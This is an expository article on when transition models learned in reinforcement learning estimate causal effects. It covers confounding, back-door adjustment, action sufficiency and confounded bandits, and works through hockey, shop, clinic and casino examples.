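# Causal interpretation of transition models learned from an agent's own actions

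## What a transition model predicts, and two ways to read it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns what to do by acting and observing what follows. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. It then observes the new state and chooses again. From this experience, the agent can estimate what each action leads to and use the estimates to plan. The estimates may describe the effects of the actions or only what tended to accompany them. The calculation is the same in both cases, and which one the estimates describe depends on how the actions in the data were chosen.

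A shop with a single shelf illustrates the terms. Each evening the shelf is full or empty (the state), and the manager orders new stock or does not (the action). The next day, the shop makes a profit or does not (the reward). The manager's rule for ordering is a policy. It can be deterministic, such as "order whenever the shelf is empty", or random, such as "order with 80% probability each evening". The history is everything the manager has observed and done so far, and a good policy may need all of it. For example, if the supplier has been late three weeks in a row, the manager has reason to order early even if the shelf is full.

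A transition model estimates the probability of the next state, given the present state and an action. This is usually written P(s′ | s, a), where s is the present state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. A reward model does the same for the reward. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, notes that reinforcement learning researchers call this pair a "model", whereas economists use the word for a specification of preferences, beliefs, constraints and an equilibrium concept. An agent can use both models to simulate a month under different ordering rules before it places any orders.

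The simplest way to get a transition model is to count. Suppose the shop's ledger contains 200 evenings on which the shelf was empty and the manager ordered, and the shelf was full the next day after 180 of them (invented figures). The estimated probability of a full shelf is then 180/200, or 0.9. Counting doesn't work when states are camera images or passages of text, because no state comes up twice. Engineers instead fit a neural network that takes s and a as input and gives a probability for each possible s′, adjusting it to make the observed next states as probable as possible. On a small table like the shop's, this maximum-likelihood fit gives exactly the counted fraction, so the network is a way of counting with some smoothing between similar cases.

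The behaviour policy is the policy that chose the actions in the data. It may be the learner's own, as when a stock-control program runs a shop and learns from the results, or someone else's, as when the program learns from the manager's old ledgers.

### Seeing and doing

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate the two readings with an example from Judea Pearl. Visiting the doctor is correlated with illness, but staying away doesn't make anyone healthier. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are ill. Sixty of them go to the doctor, as do 40 healthy people who want a check-up, so 60% of visitors are ill, compared with about 4% of the 900 people who stay at home. If the mayor instead sent all 1,000 people to the doctor, 10% of the visitors would be ill, the same share as in the whole town.

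The 60% is an observational probability, P(ill | visit), which is how often the outcome occurs when people are seen to take the action. The 10% is an interventional probability, P(ill | do(visit)), which is how often the outcome would occur if something set the action regardless of its usual causes. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) write in *The Effects of Interventions* that when we condition on a variable "we change nothing" and only narrow our attention to the cases where it took a certain value, whereas intervening changes the system.

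The do-notation is defined on a graph with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. The operation do(a) removes every arrow into the action, sets the action to a, and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the same operation as replacing the mechanism, or rule, that normally produces the action and keeping all the others. In the town, this removes the arrow from illness to visit, so visits no longer carry information about who is ill.

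In that example the illness comes before the visit, whereas a transition model predicts what comes after an action. Schulte and Poupart rely on this difference. A later state cannot cause an earlier action, so dated records remove one source of error, and the two probabilities can differ only if something earlier influenced both the action and the outcome. For example, a model might predict who will be ill tomorrow from who visited the doctor today. People who are ill today are more likely both to visit the doctor and to be ill tomorrow. A model without a record of today's illness will therefore find that visits predict illness, and a planner that mistook this prediction for an effect would keep people away from doctors.

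Today's illness is a confounder here, meaning a common cause of the action and the outcome that the model does not condition on. (Usage varies, and the textbook section *Inferring Causality* does not require the common cause to be missing from the records.) If the model did condition on today's illness, it would compare ill visitors with ill non-visitors, and any remaining difference would be the effect of seeing the doctor, provided nothing else affected both visits and health.

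### Adjusting for a common cause

When the common cause is on record, the interventional probability is often recoverable without any intervention. Write z for the common cause. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set the two quantities side by side for rewards, and for next states the pair reads:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_z P(s′ | s, a, z) · P(z | s, a)

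P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_z P(s′ | s, a, z) · P(z | s)

The second line is the back-door adjustment. Both lines average the same predictions, one for each value of z, but with different weights. The first line, for seeing, weights each prediction by how common its z is among the cases in situation s where the action was a. For doing, the weights come from all cases in s, because an action set from outside does not select for any particular z.

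Pearl and colleagues work through a case with 700 patients, half of whom took a drug. Of those who took it 78% recovered, against 83% of those who did not, so the drug looks harmful. But men recovered more often than women with or without it, and three quarters of the takers were women. Men make up 51% of all the patients. The adjustment takes two lines:

do(drug): 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49 = 0.832

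do(no drug): 0.87 × 0.51 + 0.69 × 0.49 = 0.782

In each line, the first number is the recovery rate among men and the third is the rate among women. The drug raises recovery by five percentage points. The raw 78% is an average of the same 0.93 and 0.73, weighted by one quarter and three quarters because a quarter of the people who took the drug were men and the rest were women.

If a coin toss had decided who got the drug, both groups would have had the same proportion of men and women, apart from chance. The weights P(z | s, a) and P(z | s) would then be equal, and so would the two probabilities. A randomised experiment therefore needs no adjustment. This matters for agents too, because many of them choose actions partly at random.

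Adjusting for every recorded variable can distort the estimate of an action's effect. In another of Pearl and colleagues' examples, the drug works partly by changing blood pressure, which the doctors measure at the end of the study. Comparing only patients with equal final blood pressure would remove part of the drug's effect from the estimate. Under their rule, the back-door criterion, the variables in z must not be effects of the action, and they must block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. Applying the rule requires a correct causal diagram, which can't be determined from the data alone.

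Adjustment also requires cases of each action in similar circumstances, so that their outcomes can be averaged. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic where physicians give treatment A to the oldest fifth of patients and treatment B to everyone else. The youngest 40% of all patients would recover with A and the youngest 30% with B, so A is better (these figures set a free parameter of their example to 0.1). In the clinic's records, though, nobody who received A recovered, because they were all old, while 37.5% of those who received B did.

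Recording the patients' ages would not fix the estimate, because the back-door formula requires the recovery rate of young patients on treatment A, and no young patient received it. The data violate coverage, or positivity, which is the condition that the behaviour policy took each action of interest with non-zero probability in each situation of interest. An agent that gathers its own data needs coverage too. According to *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021), such an agent can estimate its transition model for every history and action only if its policy gives every action a non-zero probability in every history. For a case that never occurred, a table of counts has a blank (zero divided by zero), but a neural network still returns a number. This is how robot models trained mostly on successful actions go wrong.

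### Why the question is easy to miss

In probability theory, the bar in P(s′ | s, a) means conditioning. We take a joint distribution over states, actions and next states, and keep only the cases where s and a occurred. The action must therefore be a random variable with its own probability, so its value may be evidence about whatever produced it.

In reinforcement learning, the same vertical bar means something else. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) points out that this field, like control engineering, treats actions as indexes over families of distributions rather than as random variables. Each pair of state and action has its own distribution over next states, and choosing an action in a given state selects one of these distributions. The choice is no evidence about the weather or the supplier, because the formalism contains no distribution over actions from which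 to infer such things.

On this reading, P(s′ | s, a) is interventional by definition, and writing do(a) would add nothing. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* reaches the same conclusion starting from a causal framework. It shows that the interventional query about the next observation is the standard transition model that model-based reinforcement learning (which plans with a learned model) tries to estimate.

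The definition of a transition model specifies an interventional probability for each next state s′, given that the agent takes action a in state s. A learner has to estimate these probabilities from data, by counting or by fitting. As the data grow, the fraction of recorded cases of s and a that led to s′ converges to the observational probability under whatever behaviour policy produced the records. The estimate is right only if this observational probability equals the interventional one. Otherwise, more data will shrink the random error around the wrong number. The target and the estimate usually go by the same symbol, so the notation does not distinguish them.

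Working habits add to this. Rawat describes econometrics as a culture of inference, whose practitioners mostly receive data in which people's choices are correlated with unobserved causes of the outcomes. They have learned to ask first whether the data can identify an effect at all. Researchers in reinforcement learning have traditionally had what Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence": they own the process that generates the data, can inject whatever variation they like, and worry mainly about computing time. Not asking about identification first does little harm in that setting, since an agent's own experience can suffice, as Schulte and Poupart prove under conditions that the examples of the athlete and the coach will illustrate. It becomes a problem when researchers work with logs that somebody else produced.

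This also partly explains why the literature can seem to contradict itself. da Costa Cunha and colleagues write that standard methods rest on associations and miss the underlying causal mechanisms. Schulte and Poupart hold that conditional probabilities are causal in online learning, where the agent learns by interacting directly with its environment. I see no contradiction once the data are specified. An association between action and outcome is an effect unless an omitted common cause contributed to it, in which case the association is misleading.

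### The Markov property does not settle it

Most of reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which holds when the present state and action contain everything in the past that helps predict what comes next. Confounding can still occur when this property holds, and Bareinboim and colleagues show why with a shop like the one above.

In their shop, an unrecorded factor, which they call an operating error, influences both the manager's order and the profit at the end of the same day. The error is present on nine days out of ten, independently of the day before, so the example isn't realistic. In the ledger, the average profit is 0.1 a day for every combination of shelf and order. If a program sets the orders instead, the error no longer influences them, and the average profit becomes 0.82 a day when the order matches the shelf (order when it is full, hold off when it is empty) and 0.18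 when it does not. The Markov property holds in both cases because the errors are independent from day to day, and each set of figures defines a regular decision problem. But a planner working from the ledger would value every ordering rule at 0.1 a day and have no reason to pick the one that earns 0.82.

They then construct a rival shop in which the order has no influence on profit whatever.

| | Average profit in the ledger | Order set to match the shelf | Order set not to match |
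|---|---|---|---|
| Original shop | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Rival shop | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The profit figures in the two ledgers agree, however many years they cover, yet in one shop the choice of ordering rule can move the average profit from 0.18 to 0.82 and in the other it changes nothing. Bareinboim and colleagues state the general result as a proposition: for any environment with this causal structure there is another with the same observational transition and reward probabilities and different interventional ones. (Anyone who checks the example by hand should stick to the profits. The transition equations printed for the rival shop do not match the original's ledger when the shelf is full and no order goes out.)

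So to choose between the two readings, we need to know what caused the actions, whether the model includes those causes, and whether the agent tried the alternatives. In the original shop, the shelf and the operating error caused the orders, and the manager both ordered and held off at each shelf level. But the model includes only the shelf, and the missing error is enough to make the 0.1 useless for planning. At the clinic, age decided the treatment, but the records omitted it, and no young patient received treatment A. Adding the patients' ages would supply the missing cause, but there would still be no data on young patients given treatment A.

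## An athlete and a coach who learn from the same games

Whether the data leave out a cause of the actions depends on who is learning. Schulte and Poupart illustrate this with an ice hockey story in their talk *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*. The coach of the Vancouver Canucks watches the Edmonton Oilers and notices that they score on half of their shots from close to the goal. He tells his own players to shoot whenever they get close. They score on only a quarter of these shots, and he wrongly concludes that his players are worse than the Oilers. The Oilers shot only when they were healthy, which he could not see, whereas his order makes injured players shoot too.

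The model has three independent facts, each true with probability 1/2: the athlete is healthy, the athlete is close to the goal, and the goalie is healthy. The athlete shoots exactly when healthy and close. A shot scores if the athlete is healthy and close and the goalie is injured. Real hockey is more random, but these rules let us count every case. The athlete knows their own health and position, while the coach knows only the athlete's position. Neither knows the goalie's health.

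Take 400 attacks that have just come close to the goal, divided evenly among the four combinations of player and goalie.

| Player | Goalie | Attacks | Shots taken | Goals | Goals if every player had to shoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Healthy | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy | Injured | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Injured | Healthy | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Injured | Injured | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
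| Total | | 400 | 200 | 100 | 100 |

A healthy athlete compares only the attacks in which the player was healthy. These had 200 shots and 100 goals, so the observational probability of scoring is 1/2. An order to shoot would change nothing in these rows, so the interventional probability is also 1/2. The coach has to pool all four rows. He also sees 100 goals from 200 shots, which gives an observational probability of 1/2, but if he orders a shot in every attack, he gets 100 goals from 400 shots, or 1/4. The coach's two probabilities differ because an Oiler's choice to shoot was evidence of good health, while a shot taken on orders is not. The 1/4 is the average of 1/2 for the players who shot and 0 for those who held back, who would all have missed.

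The order doesn't reduce the team's goals here, since both goal columns add up to 100. The coach has only misjudged what to expect. His mistake would lose the team goals if injured players had a better option than shooting. Suppose a player could set up a teammate instead, who would score 30% of the time (an invented figure) whether the first player was healthy or injured. The coach would compare 50% with 30% and order shots, and the team would score in 25% of attacks. If athletes shot when healthy and set up a teammate when injured, the team would score in 40% of attacks.

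The error carries over into longer plans. Say that a shot ends the attack, because either it scores or the defenders get the ball (a puck, strictly). If the player passes instead, the attackers keep it close to the goal with probability 1/2. The value of a position is the number of goals the team can expect from it before the attack ends. Now let the coach work out the value of being close to the goal if his players shoot at random half the time, which is how often the Oilers shot in the 400 attacks. With V for this value and R for the chance that a shot scores,

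V = 1/2 · R + 1/2 · 1/2 · V

The players shoot with probability 1/2. With probability 1/2 · 1/2 they pass, keep the ball and face the same position again. The observational R of 1/2 gives V = 1/3, and the interventional R of 1/4 gives V = 1/6. The Oilers scored in 100 of the 400 attacks, or 1/4. A coach who used the observational figure would expect random shooting to score more often than the Oilers did using their judgement, but it scores less often.

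### Why the athlete's counts are right

The athlete gets the right answer by plain counting because the counts keep healthy and injured cases apart, and nothing else except position influences the decision to shoot. Schulte and Poupart prove a general version of this as a lemma. Let X be a set of observed variables that includes every direct cause of the action A. Then for any outcome Y,

P(Y | X, A = a) = P(Y | X, do(A = a))

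The proof starts from the probability of one complete case, with a value for every variable. In a causal diagram this is a product with one factor per variable, namely the variable's probability given its direct causes. The action's factor is P(a | causes of A). Intervening removes that factor and leaves the others alone. If u stands for all the variables outside X, Y and A, and P_do for probabilities under the intervention, then

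P(x, y, u, a) = P_do(x, y, u) · P(a | causes of A)

To get P(y | x, a), we add this up over all u and divide by the same sum taken over all u and all outcomes y′:

P(y | x, a) = [Σ_u P_do(x, y, u) · P(a | causes of A)] / [Σ_{u,y′} P_do(x, y′, u) · P(a | causes of A)]

X includes all the causes of A, so fixing x also fixes those causes. P(a | causes of A) is therefore the same in every term and cancels, leaving P_do(y | x), the interventional probability.

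For the coach, x is only the position. The action's factor is 1 in the terms with a healthy player and 0 in those with an injured one, so it doesn't cancel. It removes the injured players' terms from both sums, which changes the result from 1/4 to 1/2.

Cancelling the factor also requires it to be nonzero, which is the coverage condition again. An injured athlete in this model never shoots, so the athlete's experience contains no information about what would happen if they did, and the lemma doesn't help.

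Applying the lemma requires less knowledge than applying the back-door criterion. The learner needs no causal diagram and doesn't have to know which observed variables caused the action, as long as all the causes are among them. (The observed variables should precede the action, for the reason given in the blood-pressure example.) The learner also doesn't need to observe everything that affects the outcome. Nobody observes the goalie's health, which determines whether each of the Oilers' shots scores, but it doesn't confound the estimate because it had no influence on who shot. Since the lemma applies to both rewards and next states, it also applies to the values that a planner computes from them step by step.

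### From the lemma to online learning

Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues remarked in 2021 that reinforcement learning sometimes estimates interventional probabilities directly, for example in on-policy learning, where the agent evaluates the same policy that produces its data. Schulte and Poupart set out to prove this and find out whether it holds more widely. Their work contains definitions and theorems but no experiments, so how often real systems meet the conditions remains an open question.

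They argue that an agent learning online chooses its own actions and can base them only on what it has observed. Because it learns from those same observations, it observes every cause of the recorded actions except chance. This condition is action sufficiency, and by the lemma it makes the observational and interventional probabilities equal.

The random number that picks an action during exploration isn't a confounder, even though the agent doesn't usually record it, because it affects the outcome only through the action. (It would become one if the same coin toss also decided which goalie played.) Exploration also supplies the coverage that the lemma needs. Suppose that a coin decides whether players shoot in one attack out of ten (an invented rate). Healthy players then shoot 95% of the time and injured ones 5%. In 400 attacks, healthy players score 95 goals from 190 shots and injured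 players score none from 10. The athlete then has a correct estimate for each state of health.

The coach gains much less from this. He sees 95 goals from 200 shots, or 47.5%, but the right figure for ordered shots is still 25%. His count would be right only if the coin decided every time.

The two probabilities also agree when an agent replays old data. Many agents store their past experience and keep learning from it long after their policy has changed. The old policy made different choices from the current one, but it based them on the same kinds of observation, so the learner can still see what influenced them. The probabilities also agree when the whole state is visible to everyone, as on a Go board, because no hidden variable could have influenced the moves. They can differ only when someone else's policy produced the data and the learner cannot see everything that policy responded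 to.

The journal version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), turns this into a practical test of whether the learner could execute the behaviour policy itself. The coach can't follow the Oilers' rule, "shoot when close and healthy", because he can't tell from the stands who is healthy, so he fails the test. The learner may observe more than the actor did, but not less. A program that learns to drive from drone footage also fails if the drivers braked when they saw a tail light and the footage doesn't show tail lights. So does an imitator that sees less than the expert it copies.

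Bareinboim and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define a learning task. Their definition includes how the agent gets its data, as well as the assumptions about the environment, the available policies and the measure of performance. Under this definition, the athlete and the coach face different tasks even though they attend the same games.

### What the log has to contain

The chain depends on an agent having access to the causes of its own actions, and people often lack that access. A player may hold back because of a stiffness they haven't noticed, and a gambler's urge to bet may depend on how drunk he is. The premise is more plausible for computer programs, because a program's choices can depend only on its inputs, and its interface defines what those inputs can be.

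That shows only that the causes were available when the program chose its action. The learner works from a log, which may omit some of what the program received. A robot's policy might respond to a camera image while the log contains only the coordinates of the objects. A policy with a memory might react to something from ten minutes ago that no longer appears in the current entry. If a human operator sometimes overrides the program, the operator's reasons also cause some of the recorded actions, and those reasons never passed through the interface.

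Old data raise a less obvious problem, because the policy that chose the actions changes over time. Suppose an athlete learns to shoot increasingly often as a season goes on, while the goalies get tired. Most shots in the pooled log then come from the end of the season, when scoring is easier. Estimates from the log will therefore be too high for a shot in an average game, even if the log records health and position. A model could use the full history to infer how far the season had gone, but few models condition on a whole season. Storing the policy's version with each action is enough, because once the policy's inputs and version are known, only chance affects which action it chooses.

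So the log should contain what is needed to rerun each decision: the complete input, any memory the program carried over, the policy version, and a mark on every action the policy didn't choose. Engineers can check this by feeding the saved inputs to the saved version and comparing its action probabilities with the recorded choices. If the choices vary with something outside those inputs, the log is missing a cause of the actions.

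### Questions about a particular attack

Even with a complete log, an athlete can't answer some questions. After missing a shot, for example, the athlete might ask whether a pass would have worked in that attack, against that goalie. This differs from asking how passes usually turn out, because the miss is evidence about the goalie. Such questions are called hindsight counterfactuals.

Answering a counterfactual question takes three steps. We use what happened to update our beliefs about the hidden facts, replace the action with the alternative, and predict the outcome with the updated beliefs. In the hockey model, the goalie's health stays the same throughout an attack. A healthy player who passes has a 1/2 chance of still being close to the goal at the next moment, and then shoots.

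| What a healthy player close to the goal knows | Chance that a shot scores | Chance that a pass leads to a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet about the outcome | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The shot scored, so the goalie is injured | 1 | 1/2 |
| The shot missed, so the goalie is healthy | 0 | 0 |

After a miss, the answer is no, because a pass would have led at best to a later shot at the same healthy goalie. Schulte and Poupart also consider the reverse case, in which the player passes and the team scores a moment later. The goal means that the goalie was injured, so the earlier shot would certainly have gone in, even though its chance of scoring had seemed to be 1/2 at the time.

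The athlete can learn the first row by counting but not the other two. In a second constructed rink, the goalie's health makes no difference and a fresh coin toss decides every shot by a healthy player. An attack ends with its first shot, so if each new attack in the first rink meets a new goalie, the records from the two rinks will show the same frequencies everywhere. But in the second rink, a miss is no evidence about the next toss, and a pass would still have had a 1/4 chance. The athlete can't learn which answer is right from any amount of playing. That requires a model of how the hidden facts produce the outcomes, which rests on assumptions the athlete's data can't test.

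This limit matters less for planning than it might seem, because an agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. For this reason, Schulte and Poupart doubt that hindsight probabilities have a clear use in online learning, though they mention a proposal by Yuewen Sun and colleagues to use them to generate extra simulated transitions for training. An action-sufficient learner can use ordinary counts to answer questions that leave out the result, such as "I am about to pass; what if I shot instead?"

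### What the coach can do

The simplest remedy is to record the missing cause. If the Oilers published their players' health, the coach could apply the back-door adjustment:

P(goal | close, do(shot)) = 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4

This answer is right, but it uses a success rate of 0 for injured players who shoot, and in the original model no injured player ever shot. We know that rate only because we know the model's rules. With the coin-tossing players, we could get it from the ten shots by injured players. Besides this coverage, the adjustment requires a record of every common cause, so someone who knows the hidden one has to be willing to share it. The Oilers might prefer to do the calculation themselves and tell the coach only the result, which would be just as useful to him and would keep their medical records private.

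Rawat matches problems like the coach's with methods from econometrics. One option that needs no health records is an instrument, which is something that shifts the action and affects the outcome only through that action. If the Oilers' management had told everyone to shoot on nights picked by lottery, the coach could compare those nights with the others.

A different approach is to use a proxy, meaning an observed trace of the hidden cause. Suppose healthy players skate fast in 80% of attacks and injured ones in 30%, and that speed has no other connection with shooting or scoring (these figures are invented too). In the coin-tossing games, 155 of the 200 shots come from fast skaters, which is 77.5%. If h is the share of healthy players among the shooters, then

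0.8 · h + 0.3 · (1 − h) = 0.775

so h is 0.95. Of the 95 scorers, 76 were fast, or 80%, so by the same equation all the scorers were healthy. In the 400 attacks as a whole, 55% of the players were fast, so half were healthy. The coach can now work out that healthy players scored on 95 of 190 shots and injured ones on none of 10, and the adjustment gives him 1/4 without his seeing a single medical record. The equation has a solution only because 80% and 30% differ. He would also have to know those two rates, and since he usually won't, practical methods use a second proxy in their place.

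Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use a patient's earlier and present condition as proxies for a risk profile that the doctor knew but the records omit. Their method assumes that an extra observation is available at the start, where there is no earlier one. It also assumes that certain matrices relating observations and hidden states have inverses, which is the many-valued version of requiring 80% and 30% to differ. The hidden factor must also persist, because a patient's earlier condition would carry no information about a factor that changed at random at every step. An injury that lasts all game could meet this requirement, but the shop's operating error could not, because it is drawn afresh each day.

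They tested the method on a simulated intensive care unit with nine-hour episodes, four levels of severity and three levels of treatment. The resulting policy received about 1.4% more reward than one learned by naive averaging. The naive model fitted single steps well, but its errors grew quickly over longer simulations, and the corrected model was more accurate from step 2 onwards.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the method corrects only the reward model. The transition model remains observational because it still averages over whichever patients the doctors chose to treat in each way. Second, the theorem doesn't cover the single simulation that produced the 1.4%. The theorem assumes that a matrix has an inverse, which only a square matrix can have, but in the simulation as described that matrix would need eight rows, for the combinations of severity and risk,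 and four columns, for the severities.

If the coach has neither health records nor proxies, he can still compute bounds. Half of the players close to the goal chose to shoot, and half of those scored. He knows nothing about how the others would have done. At worst they would all have missed, and at best they would all have scored:

lowest: 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/4

highest: 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4

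The true value in this example is at the bottom of the range because the players who held back were exactly those who would have missed. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the lower bound to decisions over many steps. The calculation uses the recorded rewards and next states where the recorded agent took the action being evaluated, and assumes the lowest possible reward and the worst possible next state everywhere else. Its main theorem is that the best achievable value of an action is never below this lower bound in a Markov environment with hidden causes, provided the rewards have known limits.

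The action with the higher guaranteed minimum is not always the better one. If the injured players always choose the earlier invented option of setting up a teammate, which scores 30% of the time, the coach's range for that option runs from 15% to 65%, and his range for a shot from 25% to 75%. If he picks the action with the higher minimum, he will order shots and score 25% of the time. That matches the guaranteed minimum, but setting up a teammate would have scored 30%. The ranges overlap too much for him to tell from his data which option is better.

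Sensitivity analysis narrows such ranges by limiting how strongly the hidden cause could have influenced the action. In the coin-tossing example, where half the players shoot, the coach might assume that private reasons at most double or halve a player's odds of shooting. Every player's chance of shooting would then lie between 1/3 and 2/3, and each scorer would stand for at least one and a half players who would score if ordered to shoot. The 95 goals would stand for at least 142.5 in 400 attacks, a minimum scoring rate of about 36%. The true rate is 25%. Health moved the odds from even to 19 to 1, far beyond the coach's assumed limit, and he can't discover this from his own records. Analysts usually try a series of limits and report the point at which their conclusion would change.

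The coach can address the problem more directly by learning from his own games. Schulte and Poupart are hopeful about building a model from a large body of other people's data and then refining it through online learning. The coach has begun to do this by the end of the story. His order to the Canucks depended only on their position, which he could see, so the 25% that disappointed him is a sound estimate of the order's effect.

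## A casino where the player's inclination carries information

The coach could rely on his own games because he knew what his orders depended on. Not every learner knows this about its own choices. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, describe gamblers who don't, and a casino that profits from it. (A bandit problem, named after the slot machine, is one in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options and learns how often each pays.)

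The casino finds that it can predict which of two machines a gambler will choose from whether the gambler is drunk and which machine is blinking. In the version in Bareinboim and colleagues' 2026 introduction, one machine in each pair blinks and the other doesn't. Drunk gamblers lean towards the blinking machine and sober gamblers towards the other, without being aware of it. The casino then installs machines with sensors that detect who is drunk, and sets the chances of winning as follows.

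| Gambler | Blinking machine | Gambler leans towards | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 2 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | 1 | 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | 2 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | 1 | 1 | 20% | 40% |

Half of the gamblers are drunk, and each machine blinks half the time regardless of who is playing, so the four rows are equally common. The average chance of winning depends on how the gambler picks a machine:

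following the inclination: (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15%

picking at random: (10 + 50 + 50 + 10 + 40 + 20 + 20 + 40) / 8 = 30%

going against the inclination: (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45%

The law in this story requires machines to pay out at least 30% of the time. State inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor, assign each one a machine at random and find that both machines pay exactly 30%. The casino passes, although its ordinary customers win half as often.

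### What a coin toss removes

A gambler who keeps a diary of which machine she played and whether she won will find that both machines pay out 15% of the time. Although she made every choice herself, her data are observational, because drink and lights influenced both her choice and her chance of winning, and she recorded neither. The 15% is a good forecast as long as she goes on playing as she does now, but a bad estimate of how often either machine would pay out if something else made the choice. The hockey player's counts avoided this error only because the player knew the state of their own health.

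She could toss a coin before each play. The coin toss doesn't depend on drink or lights, so her new figure of 30% is the correct interventional probability for each machine. But it doesn't help her choose, because the machines now look equally good. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran several standard bandit algorithms on the casino, and these also picked the better machine no more often than chance.

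Choosing by coin flip removes the confounding because the choice no longer depends on her inclination, but that inclination was her only clue to whether she is drunk and which machine is blinking. If she leans towards machine 1, she is either sober with machine 2 blinking or drunk with machine 1 blinking. She can't tell which, but machine 2 pays more in both cases.

### Choosing in light of the intention

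An ordinary bandit algorithm looks for the machine a with the highest P(win | do(a)). Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose to note the intended machine x′ first and then pick the machine with the highest

P(win | intended x′, do(a))

This is a counterfactual quantity, since it combines what the gambler was about to do with what would happen if she did something else. Unlike the hindsight questions about a missed shot, it doesn't depend on the outcome, so she can use it before she plays. She can also learn it by experiment. Someone stops her just before she pulls the lever and writes down which machine she was going to play, and only then does a coin decide which one she actually plays. The 2026 introduction calls this counterfactual randomisation. With invented round numbers, 400 such plays would give:

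| | Coin picks machine 1 | Coin picks machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gambler leans towards machine 1 | 15 wins in 100 | 45 wins in 100 |
| Gambler leans towards machine 2 | 45 wins in 100 | 15 wins in 100 |

The inspectors ran the same experiment but didn't write down the intentions, so they saw only the column totals, 60 wins in 200 for each machine.

With two machines, there is a shortcut that needs no interruptions. Half of all gamblers lean towards machine 2, and the floor data show that they win 15% of the time when they play it. Let q be the rate at which the other half would win on machine 2. The inspectors' figure is the average of the two groups:

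0.30 = 1/2 · 0.15 + 1/2 · q

so q is 0.45. Neither the diary nor the inspection shows any difference between the machines, but together they show how to triple the winnings. With three machines, each such equation would have two unknowns, and the gambler would need the interrupted plays or further assumptions.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl simulated 1,000 runs of 1,000 plays and measured regret, here the shortfall in wins compared with a player who knows about the drink and the lights. Thompson sampling, a common bandit algorithm, had an average regret of about 150 wins per run, as expected from the table, since 1,000 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 150. Adding the intention as an input to the same algorithm produced most of the improvement, reducing regret to 11. A version that also started with the floor data and gave extra weight to whichever machine was ahead reduced it to about 1.

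The result also holds when the two machines aren't exactly tied. In a second casino from the same paper, machine 1 pays out more often in the floor data (40% against 15%), but machine 2 pays out more often under random assignment (37.5% against 35%). A gambler who trusted the randomised trial would always play machine 2 and win 37.5% of the time, whereas one who went against their inclination would win 45% of the time.

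Going against the inclination is the best policy only for payouts like these. Suppose the casino swapped the two payouts in each of the drunk rows (an invented variation). Following the inclination would then win 25% of the time and going against it 35%, but a gambler who also knew whether she was drunk could win 45%. The inclination reflects the hidden causes, but it may not carry enough information to replace knowing them.

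The estimates also assume that the inclination keeps arising in the same way. If a gambler learns the trick and begins to feel drawn to the better machine, acting against that feeling will take her back to 15%. Bareinboim and colleagues define the intention as the last one before the act, however often the agent changed its mind, but this doesn't settle how to separate an inclination from the agent's reasoning about it.

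Once the player's intention is recorded, it can be treated as context, which bandit algorithms have long been able to use. Bareinboim and colleagues' own algorithm runs a separate copy of a standard bandit method for each intention. They argue that intention still differs from ordinary context, such as the weather, because the weather is there whoever makes the choice, whereas a randomised trial normally overwrites the intention before anyone sees it. This difference affects how the data should be collected.

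They also prove that the best rule that uses the intention is never worse than the best rule that doesn't, since an agent can always ignore its intention. The two rules are equally good when no hidden cause influences both the choice and the reward.

### Sequences of decisions

The 2026 introduction extends the rule to longer problems, in which each action also affects the next state. At every step, the policy receives the state and the intended action, then picks the action to carry out. If we treat the state and the intention as one larger state, we get an ordinary Markov decision problem. Its transition model predicts the next state and intention, and standard planning methods apply. This works because the hidden causes in its model are drawn afresh at each step.

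Their example is the shop in which a hidden operating error influences the manager's order and the day's profit. The error also affects the next day's shelf, so it distorts the transition model as well. Take the evenings when the shelf is empty and no order goes out. In the ledger, the shelf is full the next day with probability 0.1. If a program makes the decision instead, the probability is 0.82. (In this odd shop, the error can fill a shelf that nobody restocked.) The manager's intention explains the gap:

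| Shelf empty, no order goes out | Probability of a full shelf the next day |
|---|---|
| Manager intended no order | 0.1 |
| Manager intended to order | 0.9 |

The ledger contains only the first kind of evening, because the manager always did what he intended. When the shelf is empty, he intends to order nine times out of ten, so if a program acts regardless of his intention, the result is a mixture of the two kinds: 0.1 · 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.82.

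To compare whole policies, Bareinboim and colleagues weight each day's profit at 90% of the previous day's, so a steady average profit adds up to ten times its daily value. The manager's total is 1. A program that looks only at the shelf can reach 8.2. A program that asks the manager what he would do and does the opposite reaches 9, because his orders are wrong every time and so always reveal the better choice. A learner that ignores him will earn 0.08 a day less than this, however long it trains.

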